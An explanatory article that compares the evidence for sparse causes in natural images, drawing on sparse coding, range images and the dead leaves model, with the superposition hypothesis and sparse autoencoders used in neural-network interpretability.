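# Sparse Causes of Natural Images and the Superposition Hypothesis: Comparing the Evidence

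## What each assumption claims

Sparse coding describes each piece of data as a sum of a few parts from a large stock. In the 1990s vision scientists used it to model photographs, assuming that a small patch of an image contains only a few of the many edges and surfaces it could contain. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained neural networks compute internally, now apply it to activations, the vectors of numbers that a layer of a network holds for one input. They use it to look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. They justify this by the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which works because few features are active at once.

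The two lines of work share an equation and much of their vocabulary, so evidence for one can be mistaken for evidence for the other. People can check what a photograph shows by looking at the scene, but they have no independent list of what a language model represents.

### One equation, two kinds of data

Both uses start from

$$x = Da + \text{noise}$$

Here $x$ is one data point, a vector of $m$ numbers. $D$ is the dictionary, a matrix whose $n$ columns, called atoms, are directions in the same $m$-dimensional space. The vector $a$ holds $n$ latents, each giving the amount of one atom in $x$. The noise is the difference between $x$ and the weighted sum of the atoms.

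A dictionary with more atoms than dimensions is overcomplete. If its atoms span the space, it can reproduce any $x$ exactly in infinitely many ways, so the equation alone does not rule out any $x$. The constraint comes from the sparse prior, a probability distribution over $a$ that puts most latents at or near zero most of the time.

For an image patch of 16 by 16 pixels, $x$ is a list of 256 brightness values. An atom is a small picture, such as a light bar beside a dark one at some angle, and its latent gives the contrast of that pattern in the patch (a negative latent swaps light and dark). For a language model, $x$ is the activation of one layer for one token, which is a word or piece of a word. An atom is then a direction that can't be viewed as a picture, so researchers have to infer its meaning from the inputs that give it a large latent. The noise term for images includes real noise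 from the camera, while for activations it covers everything in the layer that the dictionary fails to express.

*From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, calls the second use the "dictionary-learning hypothesis", meaning that sparse sums of atoms approximate activations. This is a weaker claim than superposition because a dictionary can approximate activations well even if its atoms aren't the directions the network uses.

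### Olshausen and Field's model of images

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field set out to explain why cells in the primary visual cortex respond to small, oriented edges at a particular scale. Earlier attempts had mostly failed. Principal components analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, gave patterns that spread over the whole image patch and mostly did not resemble the receptive field of any known cell. It captures only correlations between pairs of pixels, but an edge is a relation among many pixels. Olshausen and Field conjectured that natural images have "sparse structure", meaning that any one image can be described with a few descriptors from a large set.

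Their algorithm looks for atoms and latents that minimize

$$E = \|x - Da\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(a_i/\sigma)$$

where $\sigma$ only sets the scale. The first term penalizes reconstruction error and the second charges for activity. They tried $|a|$, $\log(1+a^2)$ and $-e^{-a^2}$ for the function $S$, with similar results. All three favor concentrating activity on few latents. With $\log(1+a^2)$, for instance, a latent vector of length 1 costs about 0.69 if one latent carries all of it and about 0.81 if two latents share it equally. Training alternates between two steps. For each patch the algorithm holds the dictionary fixed and searches for the cheapest latents. Then it adjusts the atoms to reduce the error that remains, averaged over many patches.

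Olshausen and Field first tested their algorithm on artificial pictures composed of known sparse parts, some of them overlapping, and it found the parts. Then they trained 192 atoms on patches from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American Northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, the vast majority of the atoms were localized, oriented and selective for scale. The atoms were somewhat stubbier than real receptive fields, with an average length-to-width ratio of 1.3, compared with about 2 for cells.

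The latents were also heavy-tailed, with more values near zero and more extreme values than a Gaussian of the same variance. The usual measure is kurtosis, the fourth moment divided by the squared variance, which is 3 for a Gaussian (some authors subtract the 3). Kurtosis was 20 with the learned atoms, but it was already 7.0 with random atoms because the sparsity penalty pushes latents toward zero whatever the dictionary. Heavy-tailed latents are therefore poor evidence by themselves that the data have sparse causes, and the increase over random atoms is more informative. The algorithm allows an overcomplete dictionary, but the most famous result in the field used 192 atoms for patches of 256 pixels, so its dictionary was not overcomplete by pixel count.

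Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, gave a probabilistic justification for this cost. In his model, each latent is drawn independently from a distribution proportional to $e^{-\beta S(a)}$, and a patch is the sum of the atoms weighted by their latents, plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_N^2$. Up to a scale factor and a constant, $E$ is the negative logarithm of the joint probability of the patch and its latents, with $\lambda = 2\sigma_N^2\beta$ when the latents are in units of $\sigma$. Minimizing $E$ over the latents therefore finds the most probable latents given the patch. Choosing $\log(1+a^2)$ for $S(a)$ corresponds to a Cauchy prior, and choosing $|a|$ corresponds to a Laplacian prior, both of which are heavy-tailed. Lewicki and Sejnowski adopted the Laplacian prior in *Learning nonlinear overcomplete representations for efficient coding* (1997).

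Ideally, learning the dictionary would make the whole set of images as probable as possible, but this requires summing over every possible explanation of every patch. That sum is intractable, so the algorithm keeps only the best explanation of each patch. Olshausen defended this shortcut for cases where noise is low. He also questioned the prior, which treats the latents as independent. He gave natural images as an example of data for which a linear code with independent latents may not be possible, and suggested a prior that lets latents depend on one another.

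Olshausen and Field (1997) treat the overcomplete case in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*. Overlapping atoms can represent the same part of a patch, and the sparseness penalty leaves active only those needed to represent the patch. The latent of one atom therefore depends on what the others already explain, so no fixed linear filter can compute it.

### Superposition in a network

The network version begins with a claim about geometry. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a feature as a direction, and the amount along that direction gives the feature's strength. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, state it for a chosen list of properties $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_n$ of an input $s$, such as "is written in French" or "contains a dog". The hypothesis holds for that list if there are directions $w_1, \dots,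 w_n$ such that the activation $h$ satisfies

$$h(s) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(s)\, w_j$$

This is the shared equation with features in place of latents and the directions $w_j$ in place of atoms. The features may be very complicated functions of the input, because only the step from features to activation has to be linear.

A space of $m$ dimensions has at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. If a network represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and a reading along one of them also picks up other active features, an error called interference. The superposition hypothesis, put forward by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) in *Toy Models of Superposition*, is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, with some interference as the tradeoff. They demonstrated this in toy models (small networks trained on artificial data with known features)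 and suspected that it also occurs in real networks.

Prieto and colleagues give a definition in two parts. A set of features is in superposition if

1. the direction of every feature in the set has a nonzero inner product with the direction of at least one other, and
2. a single decoder recovers every feature in the set to a chosen tolerance.

$R^2$ measures recovery as the share of a feature's variance that the decoder explains. It is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that always guesses the mean. Without the second part, the definition would be too easy to meet, because a thousand directions can be drawn in a plane even if their thousand values can't be recovered afterwards.

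The answer can depend on the decoder. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features stored in a single number. Each feature is on (1) with probability $p$ and off (0) otherwise, independently of the other, and the stored number is $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder that uses a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, reads the first feature as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. It makes a mistake only when both features are on, because they cancel and $h$ is 0, just as when both are off. Its $R^2$ is $1 - p/(1-p)$, which is about 0.95 for features that are on 5% of the time and zero for features that are on half the time. The best linear decoder has an $R^2$ of 0.5 at any $p$. Prieto and colleagues accordingly distinguish linear superposition, where a linear decoder is good enough, from non-linear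 superposition, as in this example.

Neither part of the definition specifies how many features there must be. Shi and colleagues point out that two overlapping directions in a thousand-dimensional space can satisfy both parts. The claim that a network has more recoverable features than dimensions is a further one, and it is what makes the hypothesis interesting.

### Why polysemantic neurons are not enough

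People arrived at the superposition hypothesis after observing polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated properties of the input. Such neurons are unavoidable if features outnumber neurons. But their presence doesn't imply that features outnumber neurons, because they can also arise when the feature directions are rotated relative to the neuron axes.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two features, each along the axis of its own neuron, so that each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees changes them to $(1/\sqrt{2},\, 1/\sqrt{2})$ and $(-1/\sqrt{2},\, 1/\sqrt{2})$. The first neuron then holds $(f_1 - f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and the second holds $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$, so both neurons respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, since their inner product is $-1/2 + 1/2 = 0$, so the features do not interfere. A later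 layer can recover the first feature exactly by adding the two neurons' values and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$. Because the layer holds only two features in two dimensions, it does not meet the first part of the definition, even though both neurons look polysemantic.

Elhage and colleagues noted that every neuron can take part in representing every input without any superposition. Their case from polysemantic neurons applies to layers with a "privileged basis", where an operation such as the ReLU acts on each neuron separately and makes features more likely to line up with neurons. Misaligned features are more surprising in such a layer, and superposition would explain them. This is a reasonable argument for taking the hypothesis seriously, but superposition is only one possible cause. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language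 Models*, rightly call it "one hypothesised cause" of polysemanticity. In a layer without a privileged basis, the axes are arbitrary, so polysemantic neurons are not evidence of superposition.

### How sparse coding reached interpretability

People had applied sparse coding to learned representations well before 2022. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) lists a decade of such work, most of it on word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in language software. In one of the listed studies, from 2015, human judges correctly picked the word that did not belong in a group 57% of the time when the groups came from raw embeddings and 71% of the time when they came from sparse codes. Another, from 2018, used sparse coding to separate the different senses of a word.

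The toy-models paper gave the practice a theoretical basis. Elhage and colleagues described the search for feature directions in an ordinary trained network as a "relatively standard *sparse coding* problem", though an enormous one, with perhaps a thousand times as many atoms as neurons. Later in 2022, researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture took up the suggestion in an interim report. They reasoned that superposition is possible only because features are not all active together, so feature values are probably sparse. The methods of Olshausen and Field and their successors might therefore find the features. The sparsity assumption thus entered interpretability as a consequence of the superposition hypothesis. The Conjecture researchers wrote that they "expect" only a few features to be active at a time, but they had not measured this and could not have done so without knowing the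 features.

Their tool was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that they trained on the activations of another network. The encoder multiplies an activation by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a ReLU, which yields a list of latents, none of them negative. The decoder multiplies the latents by a dictionary of unit-length atoms to rebuild the activation. Training minimizes

$$\|x - Da\|^2 + \alpha \sum_i |a_i|$$

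which is Olshausen and Field's objective with $|a|$ as the cost. The unit length closes a loophole, since otherwise training could shrink the latents and stretch the atoms to dodge the penalty. What differs is how the latents arise. Sparse coding searches for the best latents for each data point, while an SAE computes them in one pass with a fixed formula. That makes it cheap enough for large networks, at the price of a cruder treatment of overlapping atoms.

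On artificial activations with twice as many known directions as dimensions, the SAE recovered the directions, which slightly surprised its makers. They also found that an SAE with too small a penalty could reconstruct the data well and still get the directions wrong. Results on a small language model differed enough from the artificial case that the makers called for more experiments before drawing conclusions. The method spread anyway, and *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) calls SAEs the most widely used tool for decomposing activations. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as a modern algorithm for the old problem of sparse dictionary learning.

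### A claim about the world and a claim about a network

That lineage is mathematically accurate, but it can mislead readers about which claims have evidence behind them. Klindt and colleagues help show where it misleads by separating two maps, one from the causes in a scene to an image and the other from the image to a network's activation. The image assumption is about the first map, which is how the world produces data. Superposition is about how a trained network stores properties of its input in the activation that the second map produces. Those properties may be causes in the scene, but a network need not represent exactly those causes.

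The two maps can behave differently. Klindt and colleagues took a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both. Adding the first two pictures pixel by pixel gives a blurry double exposure, but adding a vision network's activations for them comes close to its activation for the third. Over ten such examples, the match was clearly better than a baseline for activations (p < 0.00001) but not for pixels (p ≈ 0.88). Although this is only ten examples and one network, the result counts against easily treating evidence for one assumption as evidence for the other, because the shared equation assumes addition, which held here for the activations but not for whole images.

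Superposition also adds a bottleneck, because a network that stores $n$ features in $m$ dimensions has later layers that need to recover those features. The image model has no such requirement. If two different scenes produce the same patch, the ambiguity affects only whoever interprets the patch. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, summarize the required regime as $k \ll m \ll n$, where $k$ is the number of features active at once. They illustrate it by storing red, green and blue in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. A dark red, with one third of full red and no green or blue, lands on the point $(1/3, 0)$. A salmon with full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue lands on the same point, so no decoder can tell them apart. If at most two of the colors may be active at once, every point in the plane corresponds to a single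 combination, but salmon and white, which need all three, can no longer occur.

In the image model, sparsity describes scenes, and a photograph with many causes would merely fit the model poorly. Storage in a network, however, depends on sparsity and fails if too many features are active together.

### The separate claims

The image assumption bundles five claims, any of which could fail while the others hold.

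1. Causes exist. Separate things in the scene produce the patch, and atoms stand for them. Olshausen and Field's conjecture was more modest, since a "descriptor" can be useful for compression without corresponding to anything in the scene.
2. Few causes are active in any one patch. Heavy-tailed latents fit this claim, but they also fit a world where many causes are weakly present.
3. The causes are independent. The prior multiplies one distribution per latent, so the presence of one edge carries no information about its neighbors.
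4. Their contributions add. Opaque objects hide what is behind them, and the rival dead leaves model of images builds on that fact.
5. There are more causes than dimensions.

For activations the list is different.

1. Features are directions. This presupposes some account of what a feature is, and Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned toward the last and admitted that it is slightly circular. *Structuring Sparsity* disputes the geometry and models an activation as a sum of a few low-dimensional curved surfaces, for which single directions are too narrow.
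2. Few features are active at once.
3. There are more features than dimensions.
4. The features can be recovered. This covers two tasks. One is to read off feature values when the directions are known, which is what the second part of the definition requires. The other is to find the directions from activations alone, which is possible only if they are identifiable, meaning that no other dictionary explains the data equally well apart from changes of order, sign and scale. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) folds uniqueness into the hypothesis itself, so that every activation has exactly one sparse decomposition. Prieto and colleagues ask for much less. Identifiability can certainly fail: if two features always occur together, as *From Approximation to Emergence* notes, reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them.
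5. The network uses the features. Shi and colleagues put evidence about a feature on a scale of six levels, from its mere statistical presence in an activation up to an account that predicts how the network behaves under changes nobody fitted it to. Recovery sits near the bottom of that scale. A decoder may read out a property that the network ignores, and a later layer may rely on a feature without reconstructing its value accurately. Evidence of use has to come from interventions, in which researchers change or remove a feature inside the network and see whether its behavior changes as predicted.

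Independence is missing from the second list because the definition of superposition does not require it.

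## Direct measurements of what makes up an image

The first two claims about images are that separate things in a scene produce each patch, and that few of them contribute to any one patch. Researchers can check both claims without fitting a dictionary, either by measuring the distance to every visible surface or by rendering pictures from objects they choose and comparing them with photographs.

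### Surfaces, depths and sizes

In *Statistics of Range Images*, Huang, Lee and Mumford (2000) studied range images, which record distance instead of brightness. Their laser scanner measured distance by timing the return of its beam at 444 by 1,440 points, spaced 0.18 degrees apart. They collected 205 panoramas and analyzed the 54 from forests in Rhode Island and Massachusetts, where the statistics were more stable than in houses or residential streets. They used the logarithm of distance, so a scene and a copy twice as large and twice as far away give the same differences between pixels.

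They then picked blocks of two by four pixels that gave strong responses to filters comparing neighboring pixels. In typical blocks, the eight distances fell into two tight clusters, occasionally three. The filters give almost no response where distance is constant, so these blocks were among those where distance varied most. An average block presumably holds fewer surfaces. But each block covers less than one degree of the scene.

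For larger separations, they fitted a mixture in which two pixels either lie on the same object and have similar values, or lie on different objects and have independent values. The fitted probability of a shared object was 0.99 at 2 pixels, 0.91 at 16 and 0.73 at 256. Nobody labeled the objects, so these probabilities are properties of the fit. The figure for 256 pixels is hard to take literally in a forest, because that distance spans about 46 degrees. The fitted "object" is probably better understood as a region of similar depth. Huang (2000) put the probability for adjacent pixels at 0.988 in a doctoral thesis, *Statistics of Natural Images and Models*, which means that about one adjacent pair in 80 crosses a boundary.

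Pitkow (2010), in *Exact feature probabilities in images with occlusion*, cites measurements in which the areas of uniform regions in photographs follow a power law, with an exponent near 2 and slightly below it for some images. With an exponent of exactly 2, each tenfold range of area has a tenth as many regions as the range below it, so the regions in each range cover the same total area of the picture. Regions therefore have no typical size, and a patch may fall inside one large region or across many small ones.

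### One boundary in one patch

A patch of 16 by 16 pixels might show a surface of brightness 100 in its left half and one of brightness 60 in its right half. The simplest difference filter subtracts one pixel from its neighbor. The patch has 16 × 15 = 240 side-by-side pairs of pixels and 240 vertical pairs, which gives 480 filters. Only the side-by-side pairs that straddle the boundary differ, and each row has one, so 16 filters respond, about 3%, each with an output of −40 (right minus left). If the boundary runs along the diagonal instead, 15 side-by-side pairs and 15 vertical pairs straddle it, so 30 filters respond, about 6%. In a patch that lies inside one surface, none respond.

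Outputs like these are heavy-tailed as well as sparse. Let $p$ be the share of filters that straddle a boundary, and suppose that the brightness step varies from boundary to boundary as a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $s^2$. Over many patches, the outputs have variance $ps^2$ and fourth moment $3ps^4$, so

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{3ps^4}{(ps^2)^2} = \frac{3}{p}$$

At $p = 1/30$, as in the first patch, the kurtosis is 90. It falls to 3, the Gaussian value, if every filter straddles a boundary. Texture and camera noise also lower it, because they add small differences inside each surface.

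### Heavy tails in photographs

The first evidence that filter outputs on natural scenes are this concentrated came from Field (1987), *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*. Field applied sets of filters to six photographs without buildings or roads. Each filter was tuned to a place, an orientation and a scale, and each set had about as many filters as the picture had pixels. Field calculated the share of the total variance carried by the most active few percent of filters, rather than kurtosis. For most of the photographs, this share was highest when each filter covered between half an octave and one and a half octaves of spatial frequency (an octave is a doubling), which is close to the tuning of cells in the visual cortex.

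The best filter tuning depended on the image. The most broadly tuned filters concentrated the variance best for an artificial image of scattered dots, and the most narrowly tuned ones did for a sum of ten sine waves. Field considered six photographs far too few to prove anything, and in *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?* (1994) he measured kurtosis directly on 55 calibrated scenes. It peaked when the filters' bandwidth matched that of cells in the mammalian visual system. Ruderman and Bialek examined the whole distribution for one local filter and found that probability fell almost exponentially over nearly four powers of ten, much more slowly than a Gaussian would.

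In *Statistics of Natural Images and Models*, Huang and Mumford (1999) analyzed the logarithm of brightness in about 4,000 photographs. The kurtosis was 4.56 for single pixels and 17.43 for the difference between neighboring pixels. They warned readers not to take the second figure very seriously, because a few outliers can change it a great deal. Huang's thesis addresses this by discarding values more than 14 standard deviations from zero. It also uses 214 British photographs in which people had marked sky, vegetation, road and man-made objects by hand.

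| Difference between adjacent pixels | Kurtosis | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, for comparison | 3 | |
| Brightness, about 4,000 photographs | 17.4 | Huang and Mumford |
| The same photographs, outliers removed | 15.4 | Huang |
| The same, after averaging blocks of 16 by 16 pixels | 10.3 | Huang |
| Road surface | 7.1 | Huang |
| Man-made objects | 12.6 | Huang |
| Vegetation | 15.1 | Huang |
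| Sky | 59 | Huang |
| Distance, forest range images | 48.9 | Huang |

The high value for distance fits the boundary explanation, since a range image has no shadows or painted markings to blur the contrast between points on the same surface and points on different surfaces. Liu, Cormack and Bovik (2011) also found high peaks and heavy tails in the distributions of filtered distances in *Statistical modeling of 3-D natural scenes with application to Bayesian stereopsis*, using a database that pairs range images with photographs of the same scenes.

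The value for sky shows that kurtosis is an unreliable way to count causes. Sky contains few objects, and its differences are tiny almost everywhere. Kurtosis also rises when a collection mixes regions of high and low contrast, even if no region contains a boundary, so we can't conclude from heavy tails alone that boundaries cause them.

### The dead leaves model

A stronger test is to build pictures only from surfaces and check whether their statistics match those of photographs. The dead leaves model, which Georges Matheron introduced in 1968, builds pictures this way. It is named after the view of fallen leaves from above. Lee, Mumford and Huang (2001), in *Occlusion Models for Natural Images*, made 1,000 such pictures.

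1. Draw a disk whose radius $r$ has probability proportional to $1/r^3$, between an eighth of a pixel and 2,048 pixels.
2. Put it at a random position that does not depend on any other disk.
3. Paint it one gray level, chosen at random from the distribution of gray levels in photographs.
4. Add the next disk behind those already there, so that it shows only through the gaps, and continue until no gaps remain.
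5. Average each block of 16 by 16 fine points into one pixel, much as a camera sensor does. The finished picture has 256 by 256 pixels.

The cubic law in the first step comes from scale invariance, the observation that photographs have nearly the same statistics when shrunk. Let $f(r)$ be the density of disks per unit of area and of radius. If the picture shrinks by a factor $\sigma$, a disk that now has radius $r$ had radius $\sigma r$ before. Each unit of area now holds $\sigma^2$ times as many disks, and each unit of radius covers a range of old radii $\sigma$ times as wide. The new density is therefore $\sigma^3 f(\sigma r)$. This equals $f(r)$ for every $\sigma$ only if $f(r)$ is proportional to $r^{-3}$. In terms of area, this is a power law with exponent 2, like the one for regions in photographs.

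The model needs both a smallest and a largest radius. Without a largest radius, a single disk covers the whole picture. In *The dead leaves model*, Gousseau and Roueff (2003) showed that as the smallest radius goes to zero, microscopic disks cover everything and the image can no longer be described by shapes. They also showed that in some cases the brightness at any chosen set of points still has a well-defined distribution. The number of surfaces in a patch therefore depends on the smallest size counted.

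### How closely the model matches photographs

The gray levels of single pixels match because Lee and colleagues put them in by hand. The other matches are real tests. For differences between adjacent pixels, they fitted the density

$$f(x) \propto e^{-|x/s|^{\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha = 2$ is a Gaussian and smaller values mean heavier tails. The exponent was 0.68 for photographs and 0.78 for the model. For densities of this form, those exponents correspond to a kurtosis of about 12 and about 9, so the model's tails are somewhat too light. When they shrank the pictures, the shape of the distribution hardly changed in either case, but in the model its width fell by about a fifth for an eightfold reduction.

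Correlation between more distant pixels decays as a power of distance, with an exponent of 0.19 in photographs and 0.16 in the model. The photographs and the model agree up to a distance of about 32 pixels. Beyond that, the photographs depart from the power law, and Lee and colleagues suspected that the sky was the cause.

They also compared pairs of Haar filters, which take sums and differences within blocks of two by two pixels. When one filter's output is plotted against another's, the contours of equal probability are ellipses for Gaussian images but have corners for photographs. Each corner corresponds to a common arrangement, such as a straight edge or a T-junction, where one boundary ends at another. The model's contours have corners in the same places, though some are rounder than in photographs, which contain many horizontal and vertical edges from horizons, trunks and buildings.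 Getting these corners from disks is impressive because a disk has no preferred direction.

Lee and colleagues used ellipses to imitate vegetation and squares to imitate man-made scenes. The exponent for how the width of the distribution changes with scale was −0.09 for the ellipses and −0.11 for real vegetation. It was 0.13 for the squares and 0.15 for real man-made scenes. This is weaker evidence, because Lee and colleagues could choose the shapes and size limits separately for each category.

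The version with disks is also very crowded. With its size limits, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a probability of about 0.58 that two points one pixel apart lie on the same disk, and about 0.29 at 16 pixels. A typical 16-by-16-pixel patch must therefore contain many disks, a lot of them smaller than a pixel. After averaging, the small ones look like texture on the larger ones. When Lee and colleagues fitted the same-or-different mixture to photographs, the probability of a shared object was considerably higher than in the model, but brightness differences within an "object" grew with distance. They took this to mean that objects have parts, as a forest has trees and a tree has leaves.

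The model supports the claim that each patch has few causes only if texture counts as a property of a surface. If every leaf and pebble counts as a cause, many patches have many causes. The range images are clearer evidence because they leave out markings and shadows, though a laser that samples every 0.18 degrees also misses fine detail.

### What Pitkow derived exactly

Lee and colleagues had formulas for pairs of points and had to simulate most of the rest. Pitkow found the joint probability of the brightness at any set of points in a dead leaves picture. The calculation starts by listing every way of dividing the points among visible objects. For six points, one division might put points 1, 2 and 6 on one object, points 4 and 5 on another, and point 3 on a third. Given a division, the brightness values of points on different objects are independent, so the joint probability is easy to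 write down. Averaging over all divisions, each weighted by its probability, gives the full joint probability.

Those weights come from a recursion on the topmost object. With probability $Q_0$ the top object covers none of the points and changes nothing. With probability $Q_j$ it covers exactly the $j$-th group of points and no others, and the objects below must then divide up the remaining points correctly. What lies below is another dead leaves picture, so

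$$P(\text{division}) = \frac{1}{1-Q_0}\sum_j Q_j\, P(\text{division without group } j)$$

The probability that two points belong to the same object is the probability that the top object covers both, divided by the probability that it covers at least one. The number of ways to divide points among objects grows faster than exponentially with the number of points, which limits exact calculation to about a dozen points.

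If the points in a patch lie within a distance $u$ that is much smaller than the smallest object size $r_-$, the probability of seeing $c$ objects scales as $(u/r_-)^{c-1}$. At $u/r_- = 0.1$, two objects appear on the order of one time in ten and three on the order of one time in a hundred. This comes close to deriving sparsity, but the condition fails for the pictures that match photographs, because they contain objects smaller than a pixel.

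The exact solution also corrects the simple account of heavy tails, which depend on variation in the number and size of visible surfaces as well as on whether a boundary is present. The distribution of differences between two single points has a narrow peak and one broad component, which doesn't look much like the distribution in photographs. A real pixel averages the gray levels of everything it covers, so its value varies little when it covers many objects and widely when it covers few. Mixing these cases gives the long, nearly exponential tails.

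Pitkow's results also bear on the independence claim, because they show that independent causes can produce dependent latents for local atoms. The objects in the model are independent by construction, but a long boundary crosses several filters, so their outputs are dependent. A large output from one filter makes a large output of either sign more likely from its neighbor. The same dependence appears in photographs.

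The dead leaves model gets some things wrong. Brightness values in photographs become roughly Gaussian when divided by the local standard deviation, but those in dead leaves pictures do not, so Pitkow concluded that object boundaries cannot explain this property. Even a good match would not prove that a picture shows overlapping objects. The Moon's cratered surface looks much like a dead leaves picture because each new impact erases what was there before and small craters are far more common than large ones.

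### Physical causes and learned atoms

This evidence supports the view that the world consists of surfaces with boundaries between them, but it does not settle what a learned atom represents. In 1987, Field hesitated to call such filters feature detectors because the analysis judged them by how well they concentrated variance, regardless of whether they matched any particular object or event.

*A new jump edge detection method for 3D cameras* lists changes in depth, surface orientation, reflectance and illumination as possible causes of an edge in brightness. The patch with brightness 100 and 60 could show the side of a tree trunk or a shadow on a flat wall, and the 16 filters would give the same output for both. An edge-like atom has the same limitation, because it is also only a pattern of brightness. A range image can distinguish the trunk from the shadow, because the wall has no step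 in depth.

The counts also differ, because the patch contains one boundary but 16 filters respond to it. Olshausen and Field's learned atoms are larger than a pair of pixels, so fewer would be needed, but each still has a fixed position and angle. If the boundary moves one pixel to the right, a different set of 16 filters responds, although the cause is the same object in a slightly different place. Four numbers could describe the patch, two for the brightnesses and two for the boundary's position and angle. Sparse coding has no latent for position, so it has to represent movement by switching from some atoms to others.

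Deciding whether two edges have the same cause is also hard. Pitkow first counted two edges as sharing a cause if any one object was present at both. Under that rule, a shared cause was always the more likely explanation, regardless of the edges' positions and angles, because two separate objects often have the same background behind them. The results resembled measurements on hand-marked photographs only after Pitkow also required the shared object to be the nearest one at both edges. The brightness pattern at an edge does not by itself show which object is nearest.

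Occlusion increases the mismatch between atoms and objects. Suppose a surface of brightness 100 fills the whole patch, and a nearer object of brightness 60 covers the right half. Adding the two would give the right half a brightness of 160. A sum can produce the correct image only if the object's pattern subtracts 40 there, an amount that depends on the surface behind as well as on the object. If the background were 80, the same object would need a latent half as large. Lee and colleagues noted that models that add up transparent objects can reproduce scale invariance but miss the sharp peak at zero difference that uniform surfaces produce. A dictionary can still fit an opaque scene well by using latents for contrasts between surfaces, but those latents don't measure how much of each object is present.

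## Statistical models fitted to natural images

Range images and rendered pictures support the view that patches have causes, but they don't show whether those causes combine as sparse coding assumes. To test that, researchers treat sparse coding as a complete theory of patches and compare the probability it assigns to real photographs with the probabilities rival theories assign to them.

### Likelihood as a test

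The likelihood of a patch $x$ under a sparse coding model sums over all the latents that could have produced it:

$$q(x) = \int p(x \mid a, D)\, p(a)\, da$$

Researchers fit two models on one set of patches and then average $\log_2 q(x)$ over patches that neither model has seen. With enough patches, this held-out likelihood approaches

$$-H(p) - \text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

where $p$ is the true distribution of patches and $H(p)$ is its entropy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is zero for a perfect model and positive for any other. Nobody knows the entropy of photographs, but it is the same for both models and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The comparison therefore tells us which model is closer to the truth, though not how far away the better one still is. Lewicki and Olshausen (1999), in *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes*, add a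 practical reading: the divergence is the number of extra bits that a code based on the wrong model wastes on each image.

Differences in likelihood tend to look tiny because researchers quote them in bits per pixel. If latents follow a Laplacian distribution, a model that assumes a Gaussian of the same variance loses about 0.10 bits per latent. Over the 64 latents of an 8-by-8 patch, the loss adds up to 6.7 bits, so the correct model makes a typical patch about 100 times as probable as the Gaussian model does.

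The marginal likelihood also averages over possible dictionaries, weighted by a prior. A model with more atoms spreads its prior probability over more dictionaries, most of which fit badly, so extra atoms raise the marginal likelihood only if they improve the fit enough to compensate. Researchers can therefore compare dictionaries of different sizes without a separate test set, although the result depends on the priors they choose.

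Good reconstruction is a much weaker test of a model than high likelihood. A dictionary with one atom per pixel reconstructs television static as perfectly as it does photographs. Likelihood penalizes a model for making static probable, because probabilities sum to one and less is then left for photographs.

The two criteria can rank models in opposite orders. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, compared principal components analysis (PCA) with independent component analysis (ICA), which amounts to sparse coding without noise and with as many atoms as dimensions. ICA had the better likelihood, but when they rounded the latents to save bits and rebuilt the patches, PCA needed up to 1 bit less per latent for the same error. PCA's atoms are perpendicular, which limits the error from rounding, while ICA's atoms overlap. This difference matters for compression but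 is not evidence about how images arise.

### How sparse, and how many atoms

In 2007, Berkes, Turner and Sahani, in *On Sparsity and Overcompleteness in Image Models*, used marginal likelihood to ask how sparse the latents of photographs are and how many atoms a dictionary needs. They gave each latent a Student-t prior,

$$p(a) \propto \left(1 + \frac{a^2}{\alpha\lambda^2}\right)^{-(\alpha+1)/2}$$

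where $\lambda$ sets the scale and $\alpha$ the sparseness. A large $\alpha$ gives nearly Gaussian latents, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the Cauchy prior behind Olshausen and Field's logarithmic cost. The kurtosis is 4 at $\alpha = 10$ and 9 at $\alpha = 5$, and it is no longer finite at 4 or below.

Berkes and colleagues counted atoms by starting with three times as many atoms as dimensions and using a prior that favored short ones. Atoms that did not help explain the data shrank to zero during training. This procedure maximizes a lower bound on the marginal likelihood, and the bound treats the plausible latents for each patch as a single cluster. Under a sparse prior, a patch often has several rival explanations, so the bound is looser for sparse models and biased against them. They therefore compared levels of sparseness with a slower method, annealed importance sampling, which draws latents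 from the prior and moves them in small steps toward those that explain the data.

They first tried both methods on two-dimensional artificial data, with three atoms set 60 degrees apart and $\alpha = 2.5$. Pruning from seven atoms left the correct three at every assumed sparseness except the most extreme, where it left five. The lower bound was biased toward latents that were too Gaussian, as expected, while the sampling estimate peaked near the true value. For a more realistic test, they learned dictionaries of chosen sizes from photographs, generated artificial patches from them and tried to recover the sizes. The method recovered the sizes of dictionaries with between half and twice as many atoms as dimensions, but found too few atoms when there were between 2.5 and 3 times as many.

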